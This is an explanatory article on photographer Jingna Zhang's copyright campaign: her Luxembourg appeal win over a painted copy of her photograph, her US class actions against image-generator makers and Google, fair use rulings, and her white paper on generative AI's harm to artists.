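# Jingna Zhang's campaign against training generative AI on artists' work without consent

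## Jingna Zhang, AI training and the Luxembourg plagiarism case

Jingna Zhang is a Singaporean fashion and fine art photographer who works from the United States. Her pictures have appeared in editions of Vogue, Elle and Harper's Bazaar, and her clients have included Mercedes-Benz and Canon. In 2021 she announced that she was leaving fashion work, citing racism in the Western market. In 2022 The Hollywood Reporter put her portraits of the actress Michelle Yeoh on its cover. Her income comes from commissions and from licensing, the fees clients pay to reproduce existing pictures. Licensing in particular depends on her being able to refuse permission, because nobody pays for a photograph that anyone may reuse for free. In a statement quoted in Giraffe Heroes' *Jingna, Zhang*, she says that copyright and its protections "made the professional pursuit of my craft possible."

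She applies the same reasoning to generative AI, software that learns patterns from a large body of existing work to produce new images, text or sound. She is a plaintiff in two US class actions against AI companies and founded Cara, a platform for artists. Nanda reported in *Singapore photographer fights AI art scraping threats* (2026) that automated copying programs targeted Cara three times in August 2026. Zhang objects to how companies obtain the work they train on, and says she looks forward to AI tools that are "ethically made and equally beneficial to everyone."

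### How an image generator is made

The process starts with scraping, in which an automated program copies pictures from websites in bulk, or records their addresses, along with the text beside each picture. That text, usually a caption written for readers of the page, gives the model words to connect with images. One such collection, from the non-profit LAION, holds 5.8 billion pairs of images and text. Karla Ortiz, a concept artist who is also suing AI companies, told a US Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Karla Ortiz* (2023) that it includes almost all of her fine art.

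Next, the developer trains the model. For a diffusion model, the type behind Stable Diffusion, the developer's software adds random noise to a picture and has the model predict that noise, using the caption as a clue. The software then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to make the next prediction more accurate. After an enormous number of repetitions, those numbers encode how words relate to shapes, colors and textures. If enough captions name an artist, the numbers also encode how that name relates to a certain look. When a user types a prompt, such as "portrait of a woman with flowers," the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step until a picture matching the words remains.

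The finished model is a very large set of numbers rather than a collection of pictures, but it can sometimes reproduce a training image closely. Ortiz cited researchers at the University of Maryland and New York University who found close reproductions of LAION images in an estimated 1.88% of outputs. They searched less than 0.06% of the training data, so the real share is probably higher. Most outputs, however, cannot be traced to a single source picture.

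Artists who object to this process usually ask for consent before their work goes into the training data, credit so that the public can learn whose work a model depends on, and compensation. A company can provide one of these without the others. Adobe, for example, said it trained its Firefly model on pictures from its own stock library, openly licensed material and works whose copyright had expired. Ortiz objected that the photographers and illustrators who supplied the library had agreed to sell stock images but never had the chance to agree to training. Typing an artist's name into an image generator doesn't credit the artist either. By Ortiz's figures, users had typed the name of the Polish artist Greg Rutkowski into three image generators about 400,000 times by December 2022.

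An opt-in rule lets a developer train only on work whose owner has agreed, while an opt-out rule lets the developer use anything whose owner has not objected. With billions of images, the choice of rule determines whether developers must find the artists or each artist must find the developers. Ortiz told the senators that developers cannot remove what a trained model has learned from an artist's work, which would mean that an objection made after training only helps with later models. She asked Congress for opt-in. Zhang, who calls the unauthorized use of billions of images a violation of copyright's protection, is in effect asking for the same.

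### The Dieschburg case

Zhang's first court case over unauthorized use did not involve AI. In the spring of 2022, Jeff Dieschburg, an art student, showed a diptych called "Turandot" at the contemporary art biennale in Strassen, Luxembourg. It won the prize for young artists, which was €1,500 and a free exhibition, and was on sale for €6,500. The Cour d'appel de Luxembourg's *Arrêt N° 061/24* (2024) describes the diptych and Zhang's photograph. One panel shows the princess Turandot with her back three-quarters turned, looking round at the viewer and holding a bouquet. The other shows a young man's severed head on a platter. Zhang's photograph shows a young woman in the same pose as the princess but facing the other way, with a pale green garment slipping from her shoulders and flowers in her arms.

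Zhang took the photograph during a shoot for the November 2017 issue of Harper's Bazaar Vietnam. The Daily Beast reported that she took it for the cover, but the magazine's editor testified that it came from the same series and never ran in the issue. Zhang published it herself in January 2018. On 1 June 2022 she wrote on social media about how strongly Dieschburg's painting resembled her photograph, and two days later he took the painting down.

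Her legal demands match the artists' three fairly well. She mainly wanted an order that he stop reproducing, showing or selling anything that took the photograph's essential elements, which she took to mean destroying the panel. If the court refused, she wanted him to state that he had based the painting on her photograph. She did not ask for damages, because the fast procedure she used can only stop an infringement, and compensation is a matter for the ordinary civil court.

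Dieschburg admitted that the photograph had inspired him. He argued that Zhang could not sue over it by herself, since a stylist, a hairdresser, a florist and a make-up artist had all contributed and the magazine had directed the work. He said the photographer came last and took shots until one turned out well. He also argued that the picture was unoriginal advertising that repeated a nineteenth-century portrait convention, and gave the court copies of many paintings and photographs with very similar poses. Failing that, he argued that copyright law permits pastiche, a form of artistic imitation. Finally, he said there was nothing left to stop because he had withdrawn the painting and promised never to show or sell it.

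Zhang first sued on 5 July 2022, before the judge for urgent provisional matters, who declined jurisdiction on 14 October. By then her lawyers had filed the claim again with the civil chamber of the district court, where she lost on 7 December. Only the December ruling dealt with copyright. Mynewsdesk's *Photographer Jingna Zhang finally won her two-year copyright battle* wrongly dates the start of the lawsuit to June 2022, and Giraffe Heroes wrongly credits a district court with the 2024 win, which came on appeal.

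The judge who ruled in December rejected every argument that Zhang had no right to sue. One argument relevant to consent was Dieschburg's claim that she had told a journalist in an interview that she accepts imitators and does nothing about them. The judge answered that even if she generally let imitators be, she could still go to court when she believed someone had infringed her rights.

Zhang lost because she had not proved that the photograph was original. Under EU law, copyright covers a photograph only if it is the author's own intellectual creation, meaning it reflects the author's personality through free and creative choices. The person claiming copyright has to show those choices. The judge found in *Jugement civil n° 2022TALCH08/00195* (Tribunal d'arrondissement de Luxembourg, 2022) that Zhang had spoken only in general terms about color, lighting, make-up and flowers, and had not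 described the framing, camera angle or staging. The retouching she submitted had only lightened colors, adjusted contrast and smoothed skin. The judge also disregarded two typed statements from the magazine's side because the accompanying passport copies had no signature to compare.

Zhang told her followers that the judge had ruled against her because the model's pose was not unique, as Tobin reported in *Photographer Jingna Zhang Loses Plagiarism Case Against Artist* (2022). The pose did count against her, but less than the missing evidence did. Some of the press also misreported the decision. Lëtzebuerger Journal's *Plagiarism or not, that is (no longer) the question here* presented it as a finding that the painting was not a copy. The judge never compared the two works, because without originality there was no copyright to infringe.

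Zhang appealed on 29 December 2022 and won on 8 May 2024. The appeal judges disagreed with the first judge partly on the law, and they also had much better evidence. This time the identity papers were signed. The stylist testified that she had hired Zhang for her particular style, and that Zhang had also acted as art director, deciding to pull down the collar to bare the shoulder and upper back and directing the pose, the flowers and the loose strands of hair. The make-up artist and two photo assistants supported this account. Camera data showed that Zhang had chosen the settings manually, which contradicted the claim that she had only pressed the shutter. She also explained her use of a 130 mm focal length, unusual for a portrait, and a slightly raised angle that left half the face in shadow.

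The judges held that a work can be original without being new. They reasoned that a classic pose, a bouquet, plain clothes and a dark background may each be banal, but their combination can still carry its author's mark. In this case, they considered the combination's painterly effect, set against the model's vivid gaze, characteristic of Zhang's work.

They then applied the usual test for infringement, comparing the two works by their resemblances rather than their differences. Dieschburg had copied the woman's features, the shadow on her face, her gaze, hair and pose, the drape of the garment and the exact composition of the bouquet. He had mirrored the pose, changed the garment's color, added an earring and a round background, and replaced the chair with the handle of a Chinese saber. These changes were not enough to avoid infringement. The second panel did not help him either, because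 it hung apart from the first and the photograph remained recognizable.

The pastiche defense failed because Dieschburg did not claim to have meant a parody. Of the court's reasoning, this part has been weakened most by a later ruling. In April 2026 the EU Court of Justice held, in a case about music sampling, that a work can be a lawful pastiche if it recalls an existing work, differs from it perceptibly and uses its protected elements in a recognizable artistic dialogue with it, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CJEU Clarifies the ‘Pastiche’ Exception Under EU Copyright Law*. A painter in Dieschburg's position could now argue pastiche without claiming parody. It is less clear that he would win, because he would still have to show a dialogue with Zhang's photograph, and Dieschburg's stated aim was to absorb it into a concept of his own.

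The court granted Zhang less than she had asked for. It banned Dieschburg from showing or transferring the princess panel, with a penalty of €1,000 per day and per violation, up to €100,000, but did not order him to destroy it or to publish the ruling. It awarded Zhang €3,000 toward her legal costs; she had requested €25,000.

### What the win says about training

After winning the case, Zhang wrote on X on 10 May 2024 that using a different medium had made no difference. She added, "My work being 'available online' was irrelevant. Consent was necessary." *Cara, the new AI-free social network, will save artists?* (nss magazine, 2024) reproduces the post and quotes an interview in which she says that people in technology come from a tradition of open source and tend to think that "you put it online, so it's for people to use," whereas for artists the work is part of their identity.

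The point about consent is accurate, since the court held that Dieschburg infringed Zhang's rights by exhibiting the painting and offering it for sale without her agreement. The point about the medium also holds up, because the judges thought that a painted copy of such a painterly photograph only looked more like it. The judges did not consider online availability as a defense, and websites came up mainly as evidence of who had first published the picture. Online availability was irrelevant only in that it played no part in the outcome; the court did not rule that it can never matter.

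A 2018 ruling by the EU Court of Justice, which sits in Luxembourg but is not a Luxembourgish court, is better authority for her view of ordinary copying. A German pupil had downloaded a photograph of Córdoba from a travel website for a school presentation, which then appeared on the school's site. The court ruled that the photographer's permission was necessary even though the picture was already online, as DW reported in *ECJ rules students cannot use online photos without consent* (2018).

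Training raises a different legal question from Dieschburg's case, in which the judges could compare one finished painting with one identifiable photograph. A developer who downloads a photograph for training makes an exact copy, so resemblance hardly matters at that stage, and the dispute is about whether a legal exception excuses the copying. EU law has such an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. It applies unless the rights holder has expressly reserved the work, and for work online the reservation must be machine-readable, as the law firm Freshfields explains. The directive behind this opt-out rule also covers Luxembourg.

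The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION in Germany, and the Hamburg Higher Regional Court rejected his appeal on 10 December 2025. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI & Copyright Case Tracker*, the judges held that the data-mining exceptions covered LAION and also apply to AI training, and that an opt-out in ordinary language is not enough. The ruling does not bind courts in Luxembourg, and a hearing in a further appeal was due on 3 September 2026. But on this reading of EU law, putting a photograph online without a machine-readable objection changes what others may do with it, at least for training, so Zhang's lesson describes what she thinks the rule should be more than what it is.

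Her win would also be hard to repeat across many works. She needed four witnesses from the shoot, the camera's data and a detailed account of her choices to establish copyright in a single photograph. The court protected the combination of choices in that photograph, not her style. It treated her painterly manner as evidence that the picture was hers, so other people are still free to make painterly portraits.

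## The class actions against AI companies and the fair use defence

Zhang is a plaintiff in two lawsuits in the federal court for the Northern District of California, one against Google and the other, Andersen v. Stability AI, against four companies that make or offer image generators. Both are proposed class actions, in which a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. The judge must first certify the class by finding that the claims are similar enough to decide together. If that happens, most artists would not need to bring their own case, as Zhang did in Luxembourg, where she spent nearly two years in court over a single photograph. By late October 2026, neither judge had certified a class or ruled on the companies' main defense, fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without permission.

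### Andersen v. Stability AI

The cartoonist Sarah Andersen and the artists Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued three companies in January 2023: Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion; Midjourney, which sells a generator of the same name; and DeviantArt, an art-sharing site that had added a generator. They claimed that the companies had infringed their copyrights by training on billions of scraped images and by producing pictures in their styles. According to Knowing Machines' *Andersen v. Stability AI*, they also sued over unfair competition, the right of publicity and DeviantArt's privacy policies.

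On 30 October 2023 Judge William Orrick dismissed most of these claims but let the plaintiffs try again. He was the first federal judge to rule on a challenge to claims of this kind, as Ball, Lalla and colleagues note in *Artist's Copyright Claim against Stability AI Moves Forward*. Andersen's claim that Stability AI had copied her registered works for training survived. McKernan and Ortiz had not registered theirs, which US law generally requires before a copyright suit. Zhang was one of seven artists who joined the next month, when the plaintiffs amended their complaint. They also added a defendant, Runway, which had helped to develop Stable Diffusion. The plaintiffs allege that the companies trained on LAION's collections and that these include work by Zhang and the others.

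The amended complaint did better, and on 12 August 2024 Orrick let copyright claims against all four companies proceed. He found it plausible that a model is an infringing copy because it contains the artists' works in a transformed form, and that a company distributing the model therefore distributes the works. Both theories depend on whether the model contains the works in some form. Orrick left that question for summary judgment, the stage at which a judge can decide a claim without a trial if the important facts are not in dispute. The near-copies that researchers have extracted from Stable Diffusion help the artists, but they don't show that the model contains every picture in its training data, or any of Zhang's.

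Orrick also left open whether Stability AI had infringed directly or had induced other people to infringe. That "depends on how Stable Diffusion works," he wrote, as quoted in IPWatchdog's *California Court Issues Mixed Order in Pivotal AI Copyright Case* (2024). The inducement claim may now be harder to win because the Supreme Court limited internet providers' liability for their customers' infringement in March 2026. Midjourney is using that decision to try to narrow a separate suit by Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal. The studios reply that companies can still be liable for intentionally promoting infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*.

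Three of the four defendants in Andersen, Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt, are also being sued by EVOX Productions, a company that licenses car photographs, over about 104,000 of them. Their arguments in that suit are the best recent guide to what they will argue in Andersen. On 12 October 2026 they asked the court to dismiss the EVOX suit, arguing that training was fair use, that EVOX had sued too late and that the generated images copied only a photographic "look," according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026). The lateness argument is probably weaker against Zhang, who joined Andersen little more than a year after Stable Diffusion's public release. The argument about a look could hurt her more, since copyright does not protect a photographer's style.

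Andersen has moved slowly, partly because the artists have asked for more time. The court had planned a trial for September 2026. Orrick's order of 28 September 2026 postponed the hearing on class certification and summary judgment to 29 September 2027, and there is no trial date, according to a summary in PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). Opening expert reports are due on 8 December 2026. Orrick wrote that he did not expect to allow further delays. The copyright claims against all four companies are still pending, as are claims against Midjourney under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law that also covers false endorsement.

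### The suit against Google

Zhang and three cartoonists, Andersen, Hope Larson and Jessica Fink, sued Google and its parent company Alphabet on 26 April 2024 over Imagen, Google's image generator. They allege that Google copied their pictures several times during training. In a passage quoted in Law360's *Google Hit With Copyright Claims Over AI Image Generator*, they also call Imagen "itself an infringing derivative work," because its weights, the numbers set during training, represent a transformation of the pictures. This argument is close to the theory that Orrick found plausible in *Andersen*.

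To connect Google with their own pictures, the artists attached a list of works that they say are in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million image-text pairs. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Joseph Saveri Law Firm files another AI copyright lawsuit, Zhang v. Google* (2024) describes the list. The evidence is fairly strong for the first Imagen, since Google's researchers wrote in their 2022 paper on the model that they had trained it partly on LAION-400M. The evidence is still incomplete, because LAION distributes the addresses of pictures and a company might fail to download some of them. The artists have less evidence for Imagen 2, which Google released in December 2023. They allege that Google did not disclose the model's training data. In October 2025 the two sides were still disputing which datasets Google had to hand over and confirm it had used, according to a joint letter to the court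 in *In re Google Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (2025).

When the artists sued, Google told Reuters that it trains its models primarily on publicly available information. The court later combined the artists' suit with one by book authors. In the combined complaint of 20 December 2024, *Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2024), Zhang and nine other named plaintiffs accuse Google of willful infringement.

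Since then, much of the dispute has been about whether the plaintiffs can represent anyone else. At a hearing on 20 February 2026, Google argued that it did not need individual permission for content on its services and that a class would be too broad, according to Courthouse News' *Authors, illustrators push for copyright owner class in case against Google AI* (2026). Judge Eumi Lee questioned whether she could practically group the claims of thousands of authors and artists. Google's existing licenses are one obstacle to grouping them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google’s Vast Copyright Licenses Could Complicate AI Class Suit* (2026). An artist who uploaded pictures to a Google service may have given Google some rights over them by accepting its terms, while an artist whose pictures Google found elsewhere probably has not. If the court has to read each artist's terms separately, it loses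 most of the benefit of deciding the claims together.

The plaintiffs had also changed their definition of the classes during the case, and Lee told them to state it precisely before the hearing. She paused discovery, the exchange of evidence, until she rules on certification, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *In re Google Generative AI Litigation*. On 19 October 2026 the parties were still waiting for that ruling. They were also responding to a request from seven textbook authors to join the case and lead a group of their own, which the court will hear on 6 January 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Both Google and the authors' and artists' lead counsel oppose textbook authors'* (2026). If Lee refuses certification, Zhang can still pursue Google over her own photographs, but other artists would not be paid if she won, and Google would have much less reason to settle.

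### One photograph and the four factors

US judges decide fair use by weighing four factors in the Copyright Act, and the company has to prove the defence. If a company had copied Zhang's photograph from the Luxembourg case to train an image generator, many of the relevant arguments would be the ones lawyers are now making about language models in the copyright suits against OpenAI in New York. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, filed a brief supporting the plaintiffs there. The law professor Sag (2026) argued for fair use in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*.

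**Purpose and character of the use.** Judges ask whether the copier used the work for a new purpose (a "transformative" use) and whether the use was commercial. The companies argue that Zhang made her photograph for people to look at, whereas they used it to teach a model how words relate to shapes and light. Sag argues that judges should look at what a model produces under realistic conditions, so a near-copy that a researcher worked hard to extract would count for little. He considers the commercial motive almost irrelevant when a use is highly transformative.

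The artists' best precedent on this factor is the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling on an Andy Warhol portrait of the musician Prince. Warhol based the portrait on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, and his foundation licensed it to a magazine. The justices held that this factor favored Goldsmith because she too licensed pictures of Prince to magazines. Zhang also sells portraits to magazines, and an art director could now use a generated one instead. But most generated pictures, unlike Warhol's portrait, do not visibly use any particular photograph. The artists therefore need the judge to compare the purposes of the generator and the photograph without relying on a resemblance between two pictures.

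The nature of the work, one of the fair use factors, favors Zhang because copyright protects creative works more strongly than factual ones and her portrait is carefully staged. The companies can reply that she had already published it, which makes fair use slightly easier to establish. Judges rarely give this factor much weight.

The company copied the whole photograph, and taking that much normally counts against fair use. It responds that a model can't learn composition from part of a picture and that the public never sees the training copy. It can cite a 2003 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above both of Zhang's judges, that allowed a search engine to copy a photographer's entire pictures and show them as thumbnails. The Copyright Alliance argues that the image search cases are different. A thumbnail can lead a viewer to the photographer's website, unlike a generated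 portrait.

The artists can argue different kinds of market harm, each requiring different evidence. The generator might produce a copy of Zhang's photograph that someone uses instead of licensing the original. This is the most conventional harm, but she would have to show that it happens with her picture. The company might also have avoided paying her for a training license. The Copyright Alliance argues that a healthy market for such licenses already exists. Sag replies that many of these deals pay for access to material or an end to litigation, and that licensing at internet scale is impossible.

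The broadest argument is market dilution, the claim that a flood of generated portraits reduces demand for photographs even if none of the portraits copies hers. Sag objects that this harm is speculative and collective, and that individual copyrights are poorly suited to address it. His objection is a serious problem for a case about one photograph, because a company could remove that photograph from its training data and still generate about as many portraits. The argument would be more convincing for a class covering a large share of the images, which is another reason certification matters.

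### Zhang's own case against the defense

In public, Zhang argues less about these factors than about permission, as she does in her remarks about work posted online. On Instagram she called it dehumanizing to see her name used more than 20,000 times in Midjourney, which she described as a commercial image slot machine. PetaPixel's *Photographer Sues Google for Using Her Photos to Train AI Image Generator* (2024) describes the Google suit as an attempt to establish whether companies may build generators from copyrighted human work at all.

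Zhang's lawyers argue more narrowly that the companies copied registered works and used them to make infringing models. They can't win just by showing that nobody asked her, because fair use is a defense for copying without permission. Her objection to commercial use is relevant to the purpose of the copying, and her objection to treating online work as free is sound as far as it goes. A photograph on a public website is still under copyright, so Google's point that its training data was publicly available is not a defense by itself. To reach Zhang's conclusion, a judge would have to find that the four fair use factors favor her, but could do so without accepting that consent is always necessary.

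### How the defense has fared elsewhere

The first two major rulings on training generative models came from the same California district in June 2025. In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup held that training the Claude models on books was fair use, but that keeping pirated books in a permanent library was not, according to Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025). Two days later, in Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta over its Llama models. Because he considered the use highly transformative, the thirteen authors needed to win decisively on market harm, but they had produced no meaningful evidence of it, according to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026).

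The two judges disagreed about dilution. Alsup likened complaints about competing books from a model to complaints that schools teach children to write. Chhabria rejected the comparison because one person with a model can produce an enormous number of competing works. He warned that it is hard to justify copying books without permission to build a very profitable tool that could produce an endless stream of competing works (Barceló 2026, *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*). Neither judge accepted lost fees for training licenses as a harm, because they thought copyright owners are not entitled to payment for a transformative use.

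Chhabria's reasoning is much more useful to Zhang than Alsup's. She could win under it even if Orrick and Lee consider training transformative, as long as her lawyers can document harm to the market for photographs and illustrations. Artists have collected evidence of lost work that could help, but it would have to connect the losses to the defendants' products. Although both judges rejected lost training fees as a harm, Zhang can still claim that generated pictures cost her ordinary commissions and reproduction licenses. Orrick and Lee sit in the same district as Alsup and Chhabria but aren't bound by either ruling, and both rulings depended on the evidence presented.

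The Bartz case ended in a $1.5 billion settlement, which a judge gave final approval in July 2026, according to Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*. Anthropic was exposed over its pirated library rather than the training, which Alsup had already ruled was fair use. He had also certified a class of book owners. Zhang's suits concern pictures that companies mostly collected from open websites, so the piracy argument fits them less well. The settlement does suggest that class certification can put considerable pressure on a company.

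Government bodies have also taken opposite positions on dilution. In a May 2025 report, the US Copyright Office concluded that some training would be fair use and some would not, as noted in EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*. The Office accepted dilution as a possible harm and wrote that imitating a creator's style could affect the creator's market even when no output was substantially similar to a particular work. This is close to what Zhang needs. On 1 September 2026, the Justice Department told the court in the OpenAI cases that training language models is fair use and called the dilution theory "deeply flawed," according to ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld (2026), in *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits*. The filing did not directly address image generators, and courts don't have to follow either the Office or the Department.

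The first appellate ruling on AI training went against the AI company. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit decided a dispute between Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal research service Westlaw, and ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that built an AI search tool for lawyers. A contractor for ROSS had used thousands of Westlaw headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law, to write training questions. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for the court, rejected fair use because ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose. ROSS had advertised its product against Westlaw, and some law firms had switched.

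Madigan of the Copyright Alliance argued in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) that the decision threatens the fair use defence more generally. Authors Alliance, a nonprofit that favors broad access to knowledge, called the decision a disservice to fair use in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026). The decision helps Zhang to the extent that an image generator competes with photographers for the same jobs. But ROSS's tool only returned passages from existing court opinions and produced no new expression, so the judges did not have to decide whether creating new pictures makes training more transformative or more harmful. The decision also does not bind courts in California.

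Judge Lee may indicate her views sooner in another case before her, a suit by music publishers over Anthropic's training on song lyrics. On 21 October 2026 she suggested that "mash-up" lyrics from Claude might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Nine days later she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the types of output at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. Her comments do not clearly favour either side, but they suggest she thinks the answer may depend on what the model produces. For Zhang, that would make the evidence about Imagen's outputs more important than the list of her pictures in LAION.

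A fair use ruling on image training may come first from Getty Images' US suit against Stability AI. The judge scheduled a hearing for 13 July 2027 on motions that could decide claims without a trial, and a trial for January 2028, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Thompson sets scheduling order in Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025). If the schedule holds, that hearing will come eleven weeks before Orrick hears Andersen. Getty runs a large photo-licensing business, so it may be able to document lost sales more easily than Zhang, and a ruling based on that evidence might not apply to an individual photographer.

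## The 2025 white paper on harm to artists and style mimicry

In her white paper, *Mitigating Generative AI's Impact on Artists* (Zhang 2025), Zhang addresses the people who build and study AI models and makes a wider case than her lawyers can make within copyright law. The paper grew out of a roundtable she organized at a creativity workshop at NeurIPS 2024, a major machine-learning conference, with eight participants from the arts and seven from research and technology. She also spoke informally with dozens of other attendees and surveyed users of Cara, but she doesn't report how many answered or what she asked. People who attend such a workshop or join a platform that bars AI images probably share many of her concerns already, so the paper is better evidence of what these artists want than of how common their views are. Zhang calls it a starting point. She dated it January 2025 but cites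 an article from that March, so she must have revised it later.

Much of the paper lists tools that Zhang wants researchers to build. Artists want to disrupt training on their work, attach marks of authorship that survive training, and find out whether a model has learned from their pictures. At present they can search only datasets that someone has obtained, such as LAION's. Several participants also wanted to change companies' incentives. If enough artists altered their pictures to spoil them as training data, companies might find it easier to use work from people who had consented.

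### The comparison with human learning

Zhang rejects the common defense that a model learns from pictures as an art student does, and that students don't need permission to look. She calls this view "fundamentally flawed," partly because no human can take in billions of images or produce millions a day. The best reply is that quantity alone doesn't make learning wrong, so she has to explain why studying a billion pictures without asking is unacceptable if studying one is acceptable. She could point to the effect on the market, as Judge Chhabria did when he rejected the comparison with teaching children to write. But she weakens her case by writing that models generate from "stored, massive training datasets," because a finished model is not a collection of its training pictures.

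Zhang also argues that one model can displace tens of thousands of workers at once, which a human artist can't do. Buyers, however, gain from cheaper and more plentiful pictures. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, the researchers Goldberg and Lam concluded that their findings did not support banning generative AI in creative goods, given its benefits to consumers. Zhang is asking for consent rather than a ban, but consent would not prevent displacement. Even if a company licensed every picture it trained on, its model would still compete with photographers who had refused, and they might lose commissions.

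Zhang also argues that human artists put money back into the arts by paying for classes, museum tickets, books and reference material, while AI companies mostly don't, apart from some licensing deals with media companies. Many artists do spend money this way, but little of it goes to the particular people they learn from. A student can study a photographer's website for years without owing her anything. The argument therefore supports a general levy on AI companies at least as well as it supports requiring them to get each artist's permission.

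Finally, Zhang appeals to the custom that creative businesses get a license before they use someone else's copyrighted work commercially, as they normally do. But nobody buys a license just to learn from a picture, so the custom doesn't settle whether training requires one. Her best answer is that developers make actual copies during training, whereas a student may only look. The custom also has exceptions. *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues, 2025) notes that fan artists may credit a work's owner in a disclaimer instead of paying.

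### The figures on lost work

Job displacement is a major part of the white paper's argument, but the figures Zhang gives for it are weaker than they look. She writes that generative AI will disrupt about 203,800 US entertainment jobs by 2026. The number comes from CVL Economics' *Future Unscripted* (2024), a report commissioned by the Animation Guild and three other organizations for creative workers. In late 2023 the firm asked 300 executives and managers what share of jobs they expected AI to consolidate or replace within three years, and combined their answers with employment data. It warned that disruption did not necessarily mean job losses, and it did not estimate how many new jobs AI might create. It also left out freelancers, who Zhang rightly notes may be especially vulnerable. She places all the jobs in film, television, games and animation, but those industries account for only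 about 171,000 of them.

She applies the figure of nearly 25% of income lost to music in her introduction and to audiovisual work in the next section. CISAC's *Global economic study shows human creators' future at risk from generative AI* (2024) gives 24% for music and 21% for audiovisual work. CISAC, a confederation of societies that manage creators' rights, commissioned the study from a consultancy, which projected how much revenue would be at risk by 2028 if regulation did not change. The forecast doesn't cover photography or illustration.

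The 17% fall in graphic design and 3D modeling listings is more useful, because it had already happened. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who is AI replacing?*, studied one large freelancing platform, which they do not name. They explain their method in a 2024 working paper of the same title. They took more than a million listings from July 2021 to July 2023 and compared graphic design and 3D modeling with data entry, audio and video jobs, which they expected AI to affect less. After Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2 came out, listings for the image work fell by 17% relative to those other jobs. This comparison helps to rule out a general slowdown on the platform, but clients may have been moving from still pictures to video for reasons unrelated to AI. Graphic design made up slightly more of the listings afterward, about 24% compared with 22%.

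Zhang cites this study alongside Bloomberry's analysis of listings on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and writes that the negative impact was consistent across both. She reports Bloomberry's finding that writing jobs fell 33%, with smaller falls in translation and customer service. She leaves out that, in the same analysis, graphic design listings rose 8% and video listings rose 39%. Bloomberry started counting in November 2022, after the main image generators had come out, so it may have missed an early drop. Even so, the two sources' findings on graphic design conflict, and graphic design is much closer to Zhang's subject than customer service is.

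Newer research supports her more clearly on illustration than on visual work in general. Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) surveyed 378 professionals between October 2025 and January 2026 for *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*. Of those who answered, 54% said AI had reduced their income, 61% reported disruption to their employment or business, and 80% believed they were competing with it. Jiang and colleagues recruited mostly through online communities and told people the survey was about AI's effects at work, which they admit may have attracted people with strong negative views. Since 99% of respondents disliked generative AI, the percentages probably overstate how many artists have lost income.

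*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* avoids this problem by looking at what artists did on Pixiv, a platform for anime- and manga-style art. It found that illustrators who had not adopted AI as a main tool uploaded significantly less after a prominent image generator launched, and that illustrations got fewer bookmarks. Comic artists cut back less, which the paper attributes to comics needing a consistent style from one picture to the next. Illustrators who find customers through Pixiv depend on the attention that bookmarks reflect, though bookmarks don't measure income.

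Graphic design's share of listings on Upwork slipped from about 10.6% in the first half of 2025 to 10.5% in the first half of 2026, according to *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026). 3D modeling's share rose slightly. Art and illustration lost the same 0.14 percentage points as graphic design, but from a much smaller base, so its share fell by about a tenth. The researchers work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both have a commercial interest in the subject. Their figures are also shares of listings, which could stay flat while the total number of jobs fell.

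US earnings data give Zhang less support. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis 2026) compares artistic occupations that were more and less exposed to language models, and finds little evidence of lower earnings through 2023 and mixed evidence on employment. But exposure to language models is a poor guide to exposure to image generators, which have improved a great deal since 2023. Some freelancers can also lose work while the market grows. The Oxford Internet Institute's *The winners and losers of generative AI in the freelance job market* reports that overall demand for freelancers rose after ChatGPT's launch, while demand fell for skills that ChatGPT could replace.

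Illustrators have probably lost work to AI, but the size of the loss is uncertain, and the evidence for a broad decline in graphic design is weak. These studies measure the effect of the generators themselves, so they don't show how much of the loss artists would have avoided if the companies had asked permission first.

### Consent before benefits

Zhang argues that consent and compensation must come "before any dialogue on potential beneficial applications can take place." Otherwise, she thinks, talk of benefits will distract from harms that already get too little research. She rejects the idea that artists simply dislike new technology. Artists experimented with earlier image-generating models for years, and she was discussing AI's uses in her own work with researchers such as Yann LeCun as early as 2015.

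This makes sense as a bargaining position, because artists have less to withhold once companies have built their products and customers rely on them. It is less convincing as a rule for public debate, because how strict a consent rule should be depends partly on what the public would lose under it.

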